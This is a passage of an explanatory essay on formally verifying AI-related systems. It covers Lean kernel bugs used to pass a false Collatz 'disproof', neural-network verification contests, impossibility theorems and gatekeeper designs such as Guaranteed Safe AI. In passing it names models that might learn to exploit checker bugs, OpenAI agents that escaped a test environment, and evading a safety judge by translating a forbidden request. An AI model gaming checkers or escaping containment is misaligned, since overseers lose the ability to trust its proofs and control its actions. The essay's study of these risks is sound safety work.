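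Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Kumar's file, which AI had helped to produce, contained no gaps, and Lean accepted it.

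The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. In Lean, a type can have a parameter that it never uses. When someone defined a new type by nesting it inside another, the kernel failed to check the arguments supplied for unused parameters. An ill-typed expression could therefore get through and be used to prove a contradiction. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the contradiction to a small proof of "False", the simplest false statement. According to the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted by skybrian, they pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

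Comparator gave no protection this time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reported that Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but according to Lean's notes, the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Someone else had also reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had only recently fixed it. Two independent checkers protect against accidental errors much better than one, because the same mistake is unlikely to get past both, but someone who has studied both can write a file that exploits a different bug in each.

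Kumar had a reason to make the point. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar had helped to write. Machine Logic adds that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

The developers then reviewed the kernel. They listed twelve changes to it for Lean's 10 August release, five of which fixed definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of those five also affected people who used comparator.

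More faults turned up within days, and OpenAI's internal models had a hand in finding or exploiting several of them. The main ones across the two months, as Lean's notes describe them, were these:

| Fixed in version of | What went wrong | What other checkers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | The kernel accepted a definition that mentioned a variable nobody had introduced | Comparator was not affected |
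| 28 July | The kernel skipped the type check on some unused parameters | Nanoda lacked this bug, but the Collatz file exploited another one in it |
| 21 August | The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal, and combined these answers so that a later answer depended on the order of the questions | Nanoda caught both exploits |
| 21 August | A test for whether an expression is a proposition answered "no" when it should have reported an error | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe that Lean4Lean has no such bug |
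| 21 August | A counter in the runtime could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data | Nanoda doesn't use the runtime, so it was not affected |

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault involving remembered answers, and an OpenAI agent wrote the two exploits for it. The counter overflow shows that proofs also depend on the runtime, because Lean's official kernel runs on it. The developers also added a check on certain rules that the kernel generates and had previously trusted. By September, adversarial testing with AI had found three soundness issues, according to Lean's notes for that month.

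In 2025 Kleppmann wrote that because a proof checker is small and itself verified, it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past it. That was too confident about Lean, whose official kernel has not been verified. The argument that a model's nonsense is harmless also needs a qualification. A language model that makes random mistakes is very unlikely to stumble on a malformed type that breaks the kernel. But developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write proofs that the checker accepts, and such a model could in principle learn to exploit a bug in the checker if that is easier than proving the theorem. People and agents found all the July and August exploits by looking for them, so they don't show how often this happens by itself.

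One defence is to check important proofs with several kernels. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. But the faulty test for propositions was present in two kernels. Nanoda and the official kernel implement the same type theory, so their developers may make the same mistake at the same difficult point. A checker for Lean that was itself verified, as Candle is, would be a stronger defence, although people would still have to trust the software used to verify it.

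*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* wagers that within a year a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers. Kumar's false proof did not, since anyone who read the file, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. People read it because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that a pump controller is safe would attract much less attention because its conclusion would look ordinary, and nobody is likely to read 600,000 lines to find out how the prover reached it.

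## What about systems that were not designed to be checked?

Anthropic's proofs about existing libraries weakened the claim that only systems built for checking can be checked, but large neural networks are harder to check. Such a network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Engineers choose the general form of the formula, and a training program changes the numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down why the result works, so there is no designer's argument to turn into a formal proof.

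### A neural network that runs the pump

A trained network is still a mathematical function of fixed size, and people can prove theorems about it. Most networks consist of simple units called *neurons*. A common type multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Suppose training had produced this controller for the water tank, where y is the latest reading:

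```
a = max(0, y)
b = max(0, y - 60)
s = b - 2*a + 150.5
run the pump if s > 0
```

The tank's safety proof uses one fact about the controller, that the pump is off whenever the reading is above 90. The invariant keeps the level at or below 96, so it is enough to show that s is never positive for readings from 91 to 96.

A tool can try to show this with ranges. Here a is between 91 and 96 and b is between 31 and 36, so s is at most 36 − 182 + 150.5 = 4.5. This bound is too high to prove anything, because it combines the largest b with the smallest a, and no single reading produces both. The tool can then split the readings into smaller ranges and try again:

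| Readings | Upper bound on s |
| --- | --- |
| 91 to 91.5 | 0 |
| 91.5 to 92.5 | 0 |
| 92.5 to 94.5 | 0 |
| 94.5 to 96 | −2.5 |

So s is never positive, and the tank is safe when this network controls it. The best tools need fewer splits because they also track how each neuron depends on the input. For readings from 91 to 96, for example, s is 90.5 − y.

Questions like this are decidable for every network made of such neurons. Each neuron is either active or outputs 0, so n neurons have at most 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. Within one combination, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and a computer can quickly check whether it ever breaks a linear requirement. Checking every combination therefore always finishes.

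Checking a neural network may take far too long, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. One can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs p, q, r and so on lie between 0 and 1. For the clause "p or q or not r", a neuron computes max(0, r − p − q). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. For each variable, two more neurons compute max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is 0 only if p is exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these numbers 0, so a fast method for checking every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

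### What the tools could prove by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest between programs that answer such questions. Each question gives a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The program has to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between types of network:

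| What the network does | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts sentences that users send to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Recognises images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Recognises images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Recognises images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

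The tools for checking the aircraft networks have improved a lot. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 problems are about whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the network's answer, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters but are harder to verify, because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. Today's language models are also transformers.

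These tools make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the people who set those questions had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would rarely lose points there. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does.

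Most of the tools also assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round their results, and Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verdict when an output is very close to the limit.

These methods cannot yet verify language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal tools still work only on small networks, although recent progress suggests that they will be able to verify some properties of models with billions of parameters. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs.

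Verification also has theoretical limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input can make a given transformer produce a given answer. This problem is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually analyse. It is decidable for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, but in some cases no polynomial-time method can solve it.

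### Why "harmless" is not such a property

All these questions are about conditions on the numbers a network outputs. For the tank, the condition "s is not positive" is useful because the model connects s to the pump and the pump to the water. A language model outputs text, and nobody has a model that connects every possible text to the harm it might do.

One way around this is to define harm using an *oracle*, which labels any text as harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for bounds on the probability that a model, given one fixed prompt, writes something the oracle labels harmful.

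A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. Because the search counts only real harmful branches but may miss some, the total is a lower limit on the probability of harm, whereas a safety case needs an upper limit.

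For an upper bound on the probability of harm, they can only sample answers and accept some chance of error. Suppose someone samples 10,000 answers to a prompt and the oracle labels none of them harmful. With 99 per cent confidence, the probability of harm is then below about 1 in 1,900. If people sent that prompt a million times, the bound would still allow about 530 harmful answers. It also doesn't cover any other prompt.

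The sentence-sorting networks in the table have a similar gap. Their makers generated many rewordings of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned each rewording into 30 numbers, and the makers drew the smallest box containing all the results. In 418 cases, the winning tool proved that the network sorts everything in the box correctly, and in the other 662 it found counterexamples. These proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or check the language model's numbers.

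### Does generality itself defeat proof?

Some critics think better tools won't help because the problem is the AI's generality. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. One reply was that engineers don't have to build one that does, or don't have to connect those programs to anything dangerous. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such an AI would no longer be general.

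In this paper, an *alignment property* is a set of functions from inputs to outputs that includes at least one computable function and excludes at least one. A program has the property if the function it computes is in the set. A *universal alignment verifier* is an algorithm that decides whether any given program has the property. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite itself without restriction.

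By Rice's theorem, no universal alignment verifier exists, but that doesn't stop people from proving things about one particular AGI.

Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality also puts the boundary in the wrong place. It describes narrow AI as working in decidable theories, such as Tarski's arithmetic of real numbers, and general AI as needing the arithmetic of whole numbers. But the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler both work with whole numbers and have correctness proofs, even though people can also write unverifiable programs in the languages used for them.

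### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite systems doesn't avoid these theorems, even though real hardware is finite. The argument cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a set of objects with some relations between them.

In every finite structure that satisfies the two axioms about "comes before", some object has nothing before it. The integers also satisfy the axioms but have no first member. So the sentence "the axioms imply that some object has nothing before it" is true in every finite structure but not in every structure. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the sentences true in every structure are exactly those that have a proof, so a program can list them by listing all proofs. But Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list exactly the sentences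 true in every finite structure.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a first-order sentence that describes the complete record of a run in which M stops. The structure's objects are moments and memory cells, and the sentence requires each moment's memory to follow from the one before. If M stops, its record is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure. An algorithm that could list the sentences that are false in every finite structure could therefore be used to identify every program that never stops, which is impossible.

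So no algorithm can decide, for every design and every safety rule, whether the design is safe on all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety remains decidable for any one fixed finite system, and an engineer usually has a fixed system to check. Some claims about hardware of every size are also easy to prove, such as the claim that the gatekeeper's rule for tank designs, k + 2d ≤ C, guarantees safety for tanks of every size.

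For one fixed system, the remaining obstacle is computing time, as with circuits. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once, but practical verifiers already give up completeness.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

An AGI might also modify itself, and a proof about one version need not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the change.

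The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita infers too much from it. The paper concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general.

The tank gives a counterexample. Let each version of its software be a program that returns a switching point for each day. The tank can't exceed 100 litres if the switching point is always at most 94. Every night an updater replaces the current version with one that returns 170 − k wherever the old one returned k (or 0 if that would be negative). This updater meets all the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns the safe version that always returns 70 into one that always returns 100, which is unsafe because the level could reach 106 litres. But if the first version always returns 90, later versions alternate forever between returning 80 and 90, and a two-line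 proof shows that the tank never exceeds 100 litres.

An updater can also be built to avoid the theorem's conditions. If it installs a new version only after checking a proof that the version is safe, it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but says that this gives up some self-improvement. The loss could be large, because useful improvements would have to wait until someone or something proved them safe.

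Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another cannot solve the problem. On this view, a supervisor weaker than the system it watches sees only a limited sample of that system's behaviour, and a supervisor strong enough to see everything would itself be an AGI in need of supervision. The point about samples is true of testing. But a proof checker checks a proof that covers every input, and Lean's kernel can check proofs written by models far more capable than itself.

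*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. They may, but an unpredictable system can still be safe, as the tank's extra computer is when it has no connection to the pump.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Another impossibility theorem does apply to each particular system. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system that answers questions or says "don't know", and define three terms:

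- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer.
- Some group of people *trusts* the system if they assume it is accurate.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. For a system A that always finishes, the proof uses a variant of Turing's program G. The variant asks A, "Does this program always stop?", and loops forever only if A answers "yes". An accurate A can't answer "yes", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer.

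The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that failing one artificial problem disqualifies a system, even one that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. The problem is also one where A's answer changes the facts. The same thing happens to people. If someone asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?", she can't answer yes or no correctly, although everyone else can once she has spoken. Similarly, a different system can correctly answer that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

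Accuracy is also different from harmlessness. A system that always says "don't know" is accurate, and so is one that correctly explains how to make a poison. The earlier version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), used "safe" for what the current version calls accurate and "AGI" for what it calls human-level reasoning. The old title could easily suggest that a harmless AGI is impossible, which the theorem doesn't show.

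They extend the theorem to systems that judge whether other programs ever enter a "harmful state". The result resembles Pérez-Acle's, which shows that every sound checker fails to certify some safe program. We lose almost nothing by refusing that one program.

### Replacing the network with code

The theorems therefore allow proofs about particular AI systems, but they don't supply a method for finding them. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using neural networks to discover how to do a task, then replacing the networks with ordinary code that comes with a proof. This is easy for the tank, since the network above gives the same result as the single comparison "y is at most 90" for every whole-number reading.

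Verifying larger programs is getting easier now that AI systems write long programs and proofs by themselves. In a test mentioned in a footnote to the British programme thesis discussed below, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AI systems could also replace old programs that nobody can verify with new ones designed for verification.

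This works for tasks that have a short, exact description, such as sorting records or translating C. Nobody has a short program that recognises a cat or writes a good letter. If a network has learned to recognise cats through millions of small regularities, code that copied it faithfully might be as hard to understand as the network. People would still have no formal definition of "cat" to prove the code correct against.

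### Building from parts that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that, instead of trying to verify finished AI systems, engineers start with a few components proved to have the desired property and join them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if a system must output a probability, its last step can be a function whose values always lie between 0 and 1.

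Their most general design is a filter. A *judge* is a program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. For the tank, the judge would reject "pump on" whenever the reading is above 90, and the fixed output would be "pump off". The combined system's output then satisfies the judge whatever the network does.

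The filter needs an output to judge, so the network must finish running. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, but an AI agent calls its network repeatedly and might never stop. Melo and colleagues therefore require every system to reach a final state within a set number of steps. The journal version has a strong title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but they explain in the preprint that halting makes alignment decidable without making the system aligned, and that the check may still take far too long.

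Halting also isn't always necessary or desirable. The tank's controller is safe although it never stops, and an aircraft's controller must keep running during flight. The filter has to finish each decision.

The main difficulty is writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists. A judge for pump commands takes one line, but a judge for conversations would need a definition of harm, which is missing. Melo and colleagues also describe how someone could get around a judge by translating a forbidden request into one that the system accepts and then translating the answer back, so that the judge checks only the harmless version.

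### Proving safety for a limited time

A proof can also be limited to the next few steps. This leaves finitely many cases to check, although an AI that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans. Gumbau Mezquita lists this approach among ways to contain an AGI and objects that it prevents the AI from considering long-term consequences.

That is true if the AI itself may plan only a few steps ahead. But an AI could plan a year ahead while a verifier checks its plan one hour at a time, so a proof that covers only a short period need not limit how far ahead the AI plans.

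Hourly checks can still miss a danger that builds up slowly. Suppose an AI runs a power grid with a large battery, and each hour's plan keeps the voltage within limits but drains the battery a little. Every check passes until the evening peak, when the battery is empty. The usual remedy, as with the tank's monitor, is to require each hour to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the grid safe. Engineers can describe such states for a grid, but when an AI publishes articles or advises governments, nobody knows how to describe a state from which all later harm can be avoided.

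### Checking what the AI proposes

Dalrymple and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their 2024 framework, Guaranteed Safe AI. It needs a world model that describes how actions affect the surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI itself can be a large neural network that nobody understands. It proposes an action, a plan or a program, and the verifier accepts the proposal only with a proof that it meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can also write the proof, as in proof-carrying code. The specification can be strict or probabilistic. A probabilistic one might limit how much the AI can increase the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

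Parts of this already work for power grids. The 2026 contest included neural networks that predict how to run a grid, and asked whether their predictions stay close to the grid's limits over a range of demands. The winning tool answered 68 of the 69 questions, with 62 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Checking a single proposed schedule is much easier than proving something about a network.

The arrangement protects people only if the AI has no other way to act. OpenAI's agents found another way when they escaped from their test environment. An AI that can talk to the engineers who run the grid can also influence them, so the world model would have to include that influence.

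The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been trying to apply the framework since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind such gatekeepers.

The plan has changed a good deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI models because general ones had improved so fast. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, now the programme's director, explains that £18 million intended for training AI models went instead to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely,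 so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It ends in late 2027. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

None of these changes resulted from an impossibility theorem. Faster AI progress has made the proofs easier to produce, but the political half of the plan has become harder. The programme currently targets systems that engineers can write specifications for, such as secure software and energy systems. It has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can contain a general AI that does open-ended work.

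### Would anyone use such systems?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that AI systems restricted in these ways would be uncompetitive. If a company can sell an unverified model that does more, customers will buy it, and a verified alternative won't make the world much safer.

The contest provides some evidence for this. It included image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of the best of these classified 57 per cent correctly, while ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent correctly. For only 35 per cent of the photographs could a tool prove that small changes to the pixels, up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range, would leave its answer correct. A gatekeeper avoids this large loss of accuracy because it leaves the network as it is, but it has to reject good proposals that come without a proof.

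Ammann argues that guarantees can be an advantage in some markets. Companies hold back from using AI to balance energy grids, manage supply chains or design clinical trials because they can't trust it, and Ammann estimates that such uses are worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Where people now have to approve every step, a verified system could run faster and over larger networks than a human team could manage.

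This seems right for grids and factories, where errors are expensive and the customer can define what counts as one. It seems weaker for chatbots, research assistants and programming agents, which already sell well without proofs. Companies competing on these products have little reason to accept a gatekeeper unless a government requires them all to use one, and Ammann's own thesis treats that kind of agreement as unlikely for now.

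The objection is much weaker against verified infrastructure. A bank that runs verified software is harder to break into even if every attacker uses an unverified AI, so it benefits without waiting for its competitors to adopt such software too.
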